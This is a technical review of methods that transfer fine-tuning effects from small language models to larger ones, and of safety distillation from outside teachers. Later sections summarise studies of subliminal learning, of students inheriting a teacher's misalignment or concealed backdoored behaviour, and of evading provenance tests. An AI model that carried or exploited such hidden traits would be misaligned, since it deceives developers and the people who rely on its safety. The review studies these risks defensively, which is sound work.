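Reinforcement learning takes less compute on a small model than on a large one. Direct-OPD, a method from Feng and colleagues, therefore trains a large model on the log-ratio between a small model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It raised scores on competition maths, even for large models that were already better than the small one. But the small model's developers didn't use a KL penalty, so the log-ratio isn't the reward they trained on, and a large model can score higher on it without getting better at maths.

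### Earlier ways to steer a large model with a small pair

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined three models every time they chose a token:

log π = log π_large base + ( log π_small tuned − log π_small base ) + a constant.

This method is called emulated fine-tuning. The large pretrained model supplies the knowledge, and the bracket supplies whatever fine-tuning changed in the small model. One example asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but favours the wrong city. The large pretrained model favours the right city over the wrong one, but also puts some probability on answering with a year. Combining them produces the right city.

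Across Llama and Falcon models, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing a small fine-tuned model with a large one. It needs no training, but all three models must run for every token and share a vocabulary.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, got around the vocabulary problem by scoring pieces of text instead of tokens. The large model writes several short continuations of its answer, and the search keeps the ones with the highest

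log π_small tuned(answer so far) − log π_small untuned(answer so far),

then extends those. The large model writes all the text, so the search can't easily stray into answers that it would never give. With Zephyr 7B and its checkpoint from before DPO as the small pair, Llama 3 70B Instruct raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. Zephyr's own win rate was only about 10%. Zhou and colleagues left open whether this would work on tasks with a right answer, such as maths.

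Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO) trains the change into the large model's weights. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, take a fixed set of responses and minimise

( γ · log-ratio of the large model − log-ratio of the small model )² / length.

Each log-ratio compares a model with its own starting checkpoint. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B Instruct rose from 39.7% to 49.6%, while ordinary DPO on the same dataset left it at 39.3%. The small model had improved only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the larger model gained so much more. One possible reason is that they got the best results with γ below 1. In their dialogue experiment γ was 0.1, which trains the large model toward a log-ratio ten times that of the small model.

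Zhu and colleagues also ran a test with a known reward. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write summaries between 20 and 30 tokens long. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting log-ratio then hit that range about as well as one trained with PPO on the reward itself. So a log-ratio can transfer a simple reward from one model size to another, but length is an easy case because a model can learn it without getting better at judging content.

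The gains from WSPO may not extend to other models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which first appeared in October 2025, reports that WSPO, used as a baseline, made both large models worse. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 40.1% to 33.7%, and Llama 3 8B from 25.2% to 16.9%.

The method that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) proposes has the small pair write training examples for the large model. It scores each possible next token by

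log π_small tuned − (1 − a) · log π_small untuned,

and rules out tokens that the tuned model considers far less likely than its first choice. This is a form of contrastive decoding, an existing technique for generating text from the difference between two models. When a is 1, the score is the tuned model's ordinary log-probability, and when a is 0, it is the log-ratio. Contrastive decoding can therefore be seen as a search for text with a high implicit reward.

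The large model first imitates these examples and then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own answers. Qwen2.5 7B rose to 61.2% on Arena-Hard with a pair of 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. Values of *a* between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The paper attributes the weaker results above 0.5 to too much contrast, but in its own formula, raising *a* reduces the contrast.

### How Direct-OPD trains the student

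In Direct-OPD the student writes the responses, and the small pair only scores them. The student maximises

average log-ratio of the small pair − α · KL( student ‖ student's starting checkpoint ).

The KL term anchors the student to its own starting point, not to the small model. The ideal result is

π ∝ π_start · ( π_small after / π_small before )^(1/α).

When α is 1, this is the distribution that emulated fine-tuning is meant to sample from. Direct-OPD trains the student to match it, so the student can then run without the other models.

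The three-response example shows why this can help a student that is already better than the teacher. Suppose the small model's probabilities again change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and a larger student starts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Response | Reward | Student before training | After imitating the small model | After Direct-OPD (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
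| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Average reward | | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.81 |

Training a larger model to imitate the small one lowers its performance to the small model's level. The log-ratio excludes the preferences the small model had before fine-tuning, so a larger model trained on it keeps its own strengths and adds what fine-tuning changed. In this example the log-ratio exactly matches the true reward, but in real training runs it may not.

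The actual training takes some shortcuts. At each position in a response, Direct-OPD looks only at the student's 16 likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. It then pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion to

rescaled probability × log-ratio of that token.

For instance, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and log-ratios of −0.2, 0.5 and 3 would get pushes of −0.12, 0.15 and 0.30. Using all 16 tokens gives a less noisy update than using only the one the student wrote. Tokens outside the 16 get no direct push, however strongly the small model's training favoured them. As in ExOPD, a token gets no credit for the log-ratios of the tokens that follow it.

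The right value of α depends on the scale of the log-ratio, which differs between pairs of checkpoints, so Feng and colleagues adjust α during training. After each batch, they average the weighted log-ratios, then raise α by 1% if the average is positive or lower it by 1% if it is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. Raising α holds the student closer to its starting point. At this rate, going from 1 to the upper limit takes about 92 steps of a default 300-step run.

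### Results on competition maths

Feng and colleagues used two public pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models. In the first pair, reinforcement learning had turned R1-Distill-1.5B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, into JustRL, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. In the second, it had turned OpenMath-Nemotron into QuestA, raising accuracy from 61.8% to 72.5%. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

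| Small pair | Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| JustRL | Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| QuestA | Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

The most informative result is for R1-Distill-7B with JustRL as the teacher. This student was already better than JustRL on AIME 2024. Plain distillation lowered its score to about 50%, but Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%, so the student must have gained something other than a copy of the teacher's behaviour. The QuestA results are weaker evidence of this because QuestA was better than both of its students, so imitating it might also have helped them.

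The Qwen students didn't come to resemble the small models much, either. Feng and colleagues measured how much each student's most likely tokens overlapped with those of JustRL and QuestA, and the overlap stayed fairly low for the Qwen students throughout training.

The transfer to Qwen3 1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. This excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained on 32 GPUs for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. Direct-OPD needs this little compute only when the trained teacher is available to download.

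Training a larger model on a small model's log-ratio can save computation even for a developer who has to train the small model first. Using 32 GPUs, Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B in 160 hours and on R1-Distill-7B in 320 hours. Transferring the small model's change to the 7B model gave better results than training the 7B model directly for the same number of steps. A checkpoint from 300 steps into the small model's run gave a smaller improvement than later checkpoints.

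### When a higher log-ratio stopped helping

Direct-OPD doesn't check whether the student's answers are right, so Feng and colleagues tested whether the log-ratio could be used to judge accuracy instead, and found that it couldn't. They trained students with several fixed values of α and tracked both the average log-ratio and accuracy on AIME. For one combination of teacher and student, the run with a higher log-ratio had lower accuracy, while for another, the run with the highest log-ratio had the best accuracy. The best α also varied between combinations, so a developer can't simply copy it from an earlier project.

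Longer training responses caused a similar problem. After 40 steps with α at 1, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two exams when trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6% when trained on responses of up to 6,000. Its starting average was about 42.6%, so the longer responses roughly halved the gain.

The 6,000-token student had nevertheless moved further in the direction that the log-ratio rewards. Feng and colleagues summed the log-ratios of the tokens to which each student assigned high probability at every position in 64 long responses. The 6,000-token student had the highest total and the worst accuracy of the students they compared. The 2,000-token student's behaviour had also changed across responses of about 16,000 tokens, well beyond the length it trained on.

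Their explanation is that the student drifts into text to which both small models assign low probability. Neither small model has learned much about such text, so the ratio of their probabilities is mostly noise, but it can be large, as with the rare tokens that ExOPD can amplify. Limiting updates to the student's 16 most likely tokens doesn't help, because these tokens are likely under the student and rare only under the small models.

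Mitchell and colleagues had noted a related problem in emulated fine-tuning, where the ratio between the large and small pretrained models could become extreme on improbable tokens. When they switched off the adjustment for tokens outside the small chat model's most likely 95%, factual errors fell only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt. With a stricter cutoff of 90%, errors rose to 0.352. Noisy ratios therefore seem to have done little harm there. Training could increase the harm, because each update makes the student more likely to produce tokens with inflated scores.

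The average log-ratio has a simple interpretation that helps to explain why it says so little about accuracy. Over the student's own responses,

average log-ratio = KL( student ‖ small model before ) − KL( student ‖ small model after ).

A student can raise the average log-ratio by moving very far from the earlier checkpoint and slightly less far from the later one, even if it writes nothing that either small model would write. In the runs that used the adaptive α, the average log-ratio settled near zero, where the formula implies that the student is about equally far from both checkpoints. That is a reasonable place to slow the student down, but its answers are not guaranteed to be best there.

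The drift explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments don't isolate it. A 6,000-token response also has three times as many tokens to learn from, so the student may have moved too far in 40 steps even if the late scores were as good as the early ones. Measuring how well the log-ratio separates right from wrong continuations, early and late in a response, would help distinguish the two explanations. Feng and colleagues call their account of the length result only plausible.

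A later paper, *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), adds a third small checkpoint, from partway through the reinforcement learning, to try to separate useful changes from noise. It weights each log-ratio according to whether the early and late halves of the run changed the tokens' relative probabilities in the same direction. The method did better on maths and code than using only the first and last checkpoints, with Qwen3 students of three sizes. Someone who relies on public models can use it only if the developer also published an intermediate checkpoint.

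### The missing KL penalty

In their introduction, Feng and colleagues describe the log-ratio as "mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the weak model". They derive this from the identity behind DPO, which holds only if the small model was trained with a KL penalty. According to the papers on the two public checkpoints, neither was.

He and colleagues report training JustRL for 4,380 steps of GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers and no KL loss. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also used GRPO without the KL term, with a reward of 1 if both the answer and its format were correct and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues trained additional small models themselves, with the KL coefficient set to 0.

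Leaving out the KL penalty is a deliberate change to GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes with the penalty built into its loss. One reason to drop it is to save memory, since the penalty requires a second model for comparison. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and maths problems, removed it because the two models wouldn't fit together on the two GPUs available. GRPO's clipping remains, but thousands of small updates can still add up to a large change.

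Without a penalty, β is zero, so the log-ratio can't equal the reward divided by β, plus an offset. The training objective also no longer determines the log-ratio. If the reward is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, a model that always writes the same right answer scores as well as one that varies between many right answers. Which of the two the trained model ends up closer to depends on the starting probabilities and the course of the run.

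Plain reinforcement learning can give equally rewarded answers different log-ratios. Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6, and that training can adjust each answer's score separately. One small training step changes their log-probabilities by 0.264, 0.144 and −0.156, multiplied by the step size. The two right answers receive the same reward, but the more common one gets nearly twice the log-ratio. Their log-ratios would be equal at the optimum of a KL-penalised run.

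The log-ratio still puts both right answers above the wrong one, and in this simple setting it always will, because every step raises the right answers relative to the wrong ones. The ranking of right over wrong can therefore hold without a penalty, but the distances between scores are no longer meaningful. A real network can't adjust each answer separately, and the experiments on paraphrases suggest that raising one answer can lower another that is just as good.

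*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats an idealised model as choosing between strategies for a problem. It derives a limit in which training removes the failing strategies and leaves the relative probabilities of the successful ones unchanged, so all successful strategies would have the same log-ratio. If the starting model succeeded a quarter of the time, that log-ratio would be log 4, or about 1.39. But the derivation is based on a KL-penalised model of training, so we can't conclude from it that JustRL or QuestA reached this limit.

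The public checkpoints also differ from the ideal in other ways. QuestA was trained on hard problems with the first half, and later the first quarter, of a solution as a hint. Feng and colleagues used its log-ratio on ordinary problems without hints, so the scores depend on how that training generalised. They also used a different prompt template from the one used to train the small models, and found that it transferred slightly better.

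JustRL's responses shrank during training from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000, although its reward had no term for length. The limit of 15,000 tokens per response may have contributed, since a model that reaches it can't finish its answer. The log-ratio between R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL therefore probably favours both shorter and correct reasoning, and a student trained on it would learn both.

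The log-ratio is still *a* reward for which JustRL would be the optimum, but the same would be true for any two models. The claim that the pair stores the original reward cannot be maintained. The log-ratio does record which tokens became more or less likely, and there is some reason to expect that right answers gained probability relative to wrong ones.

### Whether a useful direction is enough

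A defender of Direct-OPD can reply that the student only needs a signal that points towards better answers more often than not, rather than the true reward, and that the AIME results show it got one. Feng and colleagues often describe their method this way, as transferring a direction of improvement. The log-ratio might even be more useful than the original reward, because it gives a score for every token.

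For maths, this reply is convincing, because the measured gains stand regardless of any theorem about KL penalties. All five transfers in the table improved the student on both exams, and two of the students started out better than the teacher on both. In the D²-OPD comparisons, run by a different group, Direct-OPD also beat plain distillation each time.

*PoEM* (2026) adds some indirect support. It predicts the effect of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining the log-ratios of models trained on other rewards. Across 20 such models, the log-ratios varied along fewer independent directions than the rewards did, so a change learned from one reward may be useful for another. But this finding also makes the original reward harder to recover, because someone who has only the checkpoints can't distinguish between rewards that produce similar log-ratios.

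The reply also gives up an important advantage. If the log-ratio equalled the trainer's reward, a developer could rely on it wherever that reward was good, without testing the student separately. With only a direction, someone must first show that following it helps this student on text like the student's own. Feng and colleagues could show this because AIME problems have known answers. Direct-OPD doesn't check answers during training, but AIME scores guided the choice of response length and revealed the failures at some values of α. The table reports scores on the same exams, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

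Before training, a developer with a few hundred graded problems could check whether the small pair's log-ratio ranks the student's correct answers above its wrong ones. The check is worth repeating on new answers during training, because the failures Feng and colleagues describe come from text that the student didn't write at the start of training.

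## Safety training with a teacher someone else made

Developers also use other people's models as teachers to make their own safer. Two methods from 2026 use an outside model's token probabilities to train a student to refuse harmful requests while keeping most of its other abilities. But the same probabilities can pass on preferences, harmful habits and knowledge of test questions, even through unrelated text. Subtracting a reference model should remove traits the teacher had before its fine-tuning, but not those it learned alongside the safety training.

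### Learning to refuse from token probabilities

Ordinary safety training is easily undone. A model that refuses harmful requests may start answering them again after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. SafeLM-1.7B, a small public model, resists this better because its developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. However, SafeLM is weak at most other tasks, and pretraining every new model this way would be expensive. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses it as a teacher for more capable students.

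The method is on-policy distillation. Suppose a student begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 5% and 95%. The teacher's log-probability minus the student's is −2.77 for "Sure" and 1.56 for "Sorry", so training makes a refusal more likely. The teacher scores the later tokens too, so a student that has started to comply can learn to stop. A second loss term trains the student on example answers to preserve its general ability.

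The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on maths problems. The last column is average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | ordinary | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM as teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |
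| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SafeLM as teacher | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | ordinary | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | SafeLM as teacher | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |
| SafeLM 1.7B | built in, then ordinary | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |

All the models were fairly safe before the maths fine-tuning, so the main benefit is that safety lasts longer. Both the teacher and the method mattered. SmolLM2 ended at 15.47% when it learned from text that SafeLM had written, and at 15.82% when it learned on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety training. The benefit was smaller for the Llama students, which come from another family and use a different tokenizer. It disappeared when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. Shang and colleagues had only one teacher of this kind to test.

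In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repair models that learned a useful skill and harmful behaviour from the same fine-tuning data. The original model is the teacher that supplies the probabilities for harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model is the teacher that supplies them for the task. Despite the paper's title, they compute the loss on stored examples rather than on text the student has just written.

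In one test, the task was writing database queries, and the repair used a different prompt template from the harmful training. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered fell from 65.0% to 2.3%, while its accuracy on queries rose from 60.8% to 61.2%. For Gemma 2 9B, the share fell from 63.1% to 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 67.0%. With a minimal template, however, the repaired Llama answered 19.3% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 18.6%, and its accuracy dropped to 48.9%.

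A developer can also avoid outside teachers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the student, with extra safety instructions, as the teacher. Shang and colleagues point out that this limits the student to the safety it can already show when prompted. But it avoids bringing in another model's traits.

### Subliminal learning

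In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher some trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write number sequences, code or reasoning steps. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, starting from the same model as the teacher. The student never saw the instruction to love owls, but it often came to prefer them. Teachers with harmful behaviour passed it on in the same way.

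In a reproduction by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, each teacher continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter rejected every continuation that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of the rest. A control student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the special instruction. Both students then answered neutral questions about their favourites.

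The effect appeared again for animals in Qwen2.5 7B, and the same setup worked for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Training on chess moves transferred preferences less well than training on numbers.

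Stricter filtering may not help. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell trait sequences from control sequences, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on that text now differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, one training step to close this gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

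Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's change overall, whatever the text is about. If the teacher took a small step to reduce some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it the same, to a first approximation.

In a model with two weights, let the output on the unrelated text be the first weight minus the second. Training raises the teacher's weights by 0.1 and 0.2, so its output falls by 0.1, and the student's step is proportional to (−0.1, 0.1). The student's first weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the overlap is still positive, at −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01.

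The theorem covers only a single small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had three extra, meaningless outputs, and the student was trained to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. It still classified about 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In 78% of the training steps, copying the extra outputs also slightly improved digit recognition. Removing the part of each step that helped with digits reduced accuracy to 10%. Identifying that part requires labelled examples of the trait, so this method can't protect against an unknown trait.

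If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two models includes all their other differences, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between different base models. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found some transfer using small Pythia and OLMo models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026).

When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among those students, the median gain over the matched control was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

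Starting the teacher and student from different models gave less protection under on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. The training text didn't mention bears, but bear-related words were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as before its fine-tuning. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, the transfer dropped sharply. Filtering the student's text therefore misses a signal in the teacher's probabilities for words the student didn't write.

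### Limits of the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each weight matrix to a set number of directions, called the rank. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

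Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later disputed the first part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences, a student trained at rank 1 named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With much more data, full fine-tuning transferred the preference too. Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also report transfer without LoRA. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

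Feng, Springer and colleagues also found that holding a student close to its starting point can strengthen the transfer of hidden traits. Penalising weight changes had this effect. So did a larger β in a DPO experiment with preference pairs chosen to carry a hidden bias; with a small β, the bias didn't transfer. They suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's trait may be a simpler way to fit the data than learning each example separately. The KL penalty used to guard against reward hacking may therefore do nothing to stop hidden traits from transferring, and could make the transfer stronger.

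### Misalignment and benchmark knowledge

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that on-policy distillation can pass on harmful behaviour as well as harmless traits like a favourite animal. The teachers had been fine-tuned to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on ordinary requests.

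For Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students trained with on-policy distillation gave such answers to 67.2% of prompts, compared with 57.6% for students that imitated the teachers' filtered answers. Using maths problems as the training prompts reduced the rate to 24.5%, still well above the original model's. In tests on Qwen3 14B, removing harmful answers from the student's own text before training on it made no difference.

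Teachers with good behaviour also brought misaligned students back close to their original level, which supports the case for external safety teachers. But good results on safety tests don't rule out hidden problems in a teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can score better on ordinary safety tests while inheriting a teacher's concealed harmful behaviour. Clipping the reward delayed the transfer in some settings but did not reliably prevent it.

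A teacher can also distort a student's measured knowledge. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on questions from two science benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. They then trained students on the teachers' number sequences or on their answers to unrelated general questions. The GPQA teachers were trained on the test questions themselves, while the ARC teachers were trained only on the separate training questions.

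Across four students, average GPQA accuracy rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on numbers and to 31.1% after training on the unrelated answers. The gain from numbers is weak evidence that knowledge transferred. In a control on Qwen3 0.6B, numbers from a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmark raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for numbers from the GPQA teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198.

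The ARC result for the same student is more convincing. Training on numbers from the ARC teacher raised the student's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.3%, while training on numbers from the control teacher lowered it to 47.4%. Most of these results come from a single training run. Even so, a student's benchmark gain after distillation may partly reflect what its teacher was trained on, and searching the student's training text for benchmark questions wouldn't reveal this.

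### What subtracting a reference removes

These experiments used teachers' text or probabilities, not the log-ratio between two of a teacher's checkpoints, so what follows about the log-ratio is inferred from the algebra. The table shows a hypothetical teacher facing three choices, each between two options. It gives the teacher's probability of choosing the first option before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns show how strongly the teacher's log-probability and log-ratio favour that option over the other.

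| Choice | Before | After | Gap in log-probability | Gap in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request or comply | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| "Owl" or "cat" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |
| "Oak" or "pine" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The teacher already preferred owls before fine-tuning, so that preference cancels out of the log-ratio. Values inherited from pretraining should cancel too, if fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. The preference for oaks came with the safety training, so it remains in the log-ratio along with the training's intended effects. The score alone can't be used to tell which effects were intended.

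Which preferences a student learns depends on the method. In plain on-policy distillation, the reference cancels out of the objective, so the student learns all three. Direct-OPD adds the log-ratio to the student's own starting preferences, so the student should learn to refuse and to prefer oaks, but not owls. ExOPD with λ at 1.25 would leave the gap for owls at 2.20 and raise the gap for oaks to 2.75, which would exaggerate the newer preference.

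The cancellation is exact only if the reference is the true starting checkpoint and fine-tuning leaves the old trait at the same strength. If fine-tuning sharpened all the teacher's preferences, widening every gap by half, the gap for owls would rise from 2.20 to 3.30, leaving 1.10 in the log-ratio.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the teacher's does not protect against newly added traits when the student starts from the teacher's own reference checkpoint, the setting where subliminal learning through numbers is strongest. At the first training step, the student and the reference are the same model, so the teacher's log-probability minus the student's equals the log-ratio. A student trained on the log-ratio would therefore begin by moving in the same direction as one trained by ordinary distillation, and the theorem of Cloud and colleagues is about that first step.

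Subtraction can also remove the safety a developer wants. SafeLM acquired much of its safety during pretraining, so comparing its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions would cancel much of the safety that makes it a useful teacher. In the models that Guo and colleagues repaired, the same fine-tuning produced both good database queries and harmful answers, so their log-ratio against the original model would reward the harmful answers along with the queries.

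### Why a safety score doesn't identify the reward

A safety benchmark tests how a student responds to certain requests, and many different rewards would produce the same responses to them. One reward might favour only refusals of harmful requests, while another might also favour answers that support a particular politician whenever someone asks about an election. Students trained on the two could get identical safety scores because the benchmark has no questions about elections.

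Even when a student refuses a harmful request, the refusal doesn't show what the student was rewarded for. A reward that favours refusing anything alarming, as the log-ratio of Qwen1.5 14B tended to, would score well on a test of only harmful requests.

Shang and colleagues trained two SmolLM2 students with the same teacher, SafeLM, one on the teacher's text and the other on-policy. Neither student gave a harmful answer to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. After the same maths fine-tuning, the first gave 16 and the second gave 5, so they had learned different things that the first test didn't detect. A perfect score on 100 requests is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on similar requests, and it doesn't measure the failure rate on different ones.

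A developer can learn more by training a control student in the same way, but with the teacher's checkpoint from before its safety training, and comparing the two students on topics unrelated to safety. Tang and colleagues and Mansurov and colleagues used similar controls to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of distillation. The comparison can reveal an unexpected preference that came from the teacher's fine-tuning, but only if the developer has the earlier checkpoint and asks the students questions that bring out the preference.

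## Establishing what a public checkpoint was trained from

Computing a log-ratio requires the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started, but most public models come with no record of it. Tests of a model's answers or weights can now detect common ancestry fairly accurately. They can identify a model's family, but not the exact checkpoint that served as the reference, the data the trainer used or what the trainer rewarded.

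### What repositories record

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, stores metadata for each model in structured fields such as licence, training datasets and parent model. Each model also has a free-form description called a model card. Uploaders write both, and the site doesn't verify the parent model they name.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. About 67% had a model card. A fine-tuned model's card was on average roughly half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs.

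*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site have no parent listed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that uploaders leave blank more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method.

Even a correct parent entry may not name the model needed to extract the reward. For example, a chat model's entry may list the pretrained model instead of the checkpoint just before DPO. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map that links models by training step and records the data and settings for each step. Such a map would identify the right checkpoint, but most of it has not been filled in.

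### Comparing answers with those of candidate parents

A fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's habits. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for this using only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The tester needs a suspect model, a candidate parent, and several control models that serve a similar purpose but certainly aren't ancestors of the suspect. The test has five steps:

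1. Draw random short prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. Record the token that each model considers most likely to come next.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate parent, and μᵢ, the share on which it agrees with control i.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis μ ≤ μᵢ against the alternative μ > μᵢ.
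5. Accept the candidate as a parent only if the data reject the null hypothesis for every control, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 46%. If the candidate and that control were equally similar to the suspect, a gap this large would occur in about one in 1,000 tests. This p-value of about 0.001 is below the strictest corrected threshold, 0.05/10 = 0.005. With 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.16, and the test would be inconclusive.

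Nikolić and colleagues ran a version with many candidate parents on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs.

The threshold limits only the errors that come from chance. Two models trained on similar data can agree often even if neither descends from the other. More prompts make that similarity easier to detect, so precision fell as the number of prompts rose. The choice of controls matters even more. Precision dropped below 10% with four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the resemblance between a model and its parent, and a developer who knows about the test can alter a model's outputs to evade it.

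### Comparing weights for independence

Anyone who can compute a log-ratio for two open models already has their weights, which allow a stronger test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

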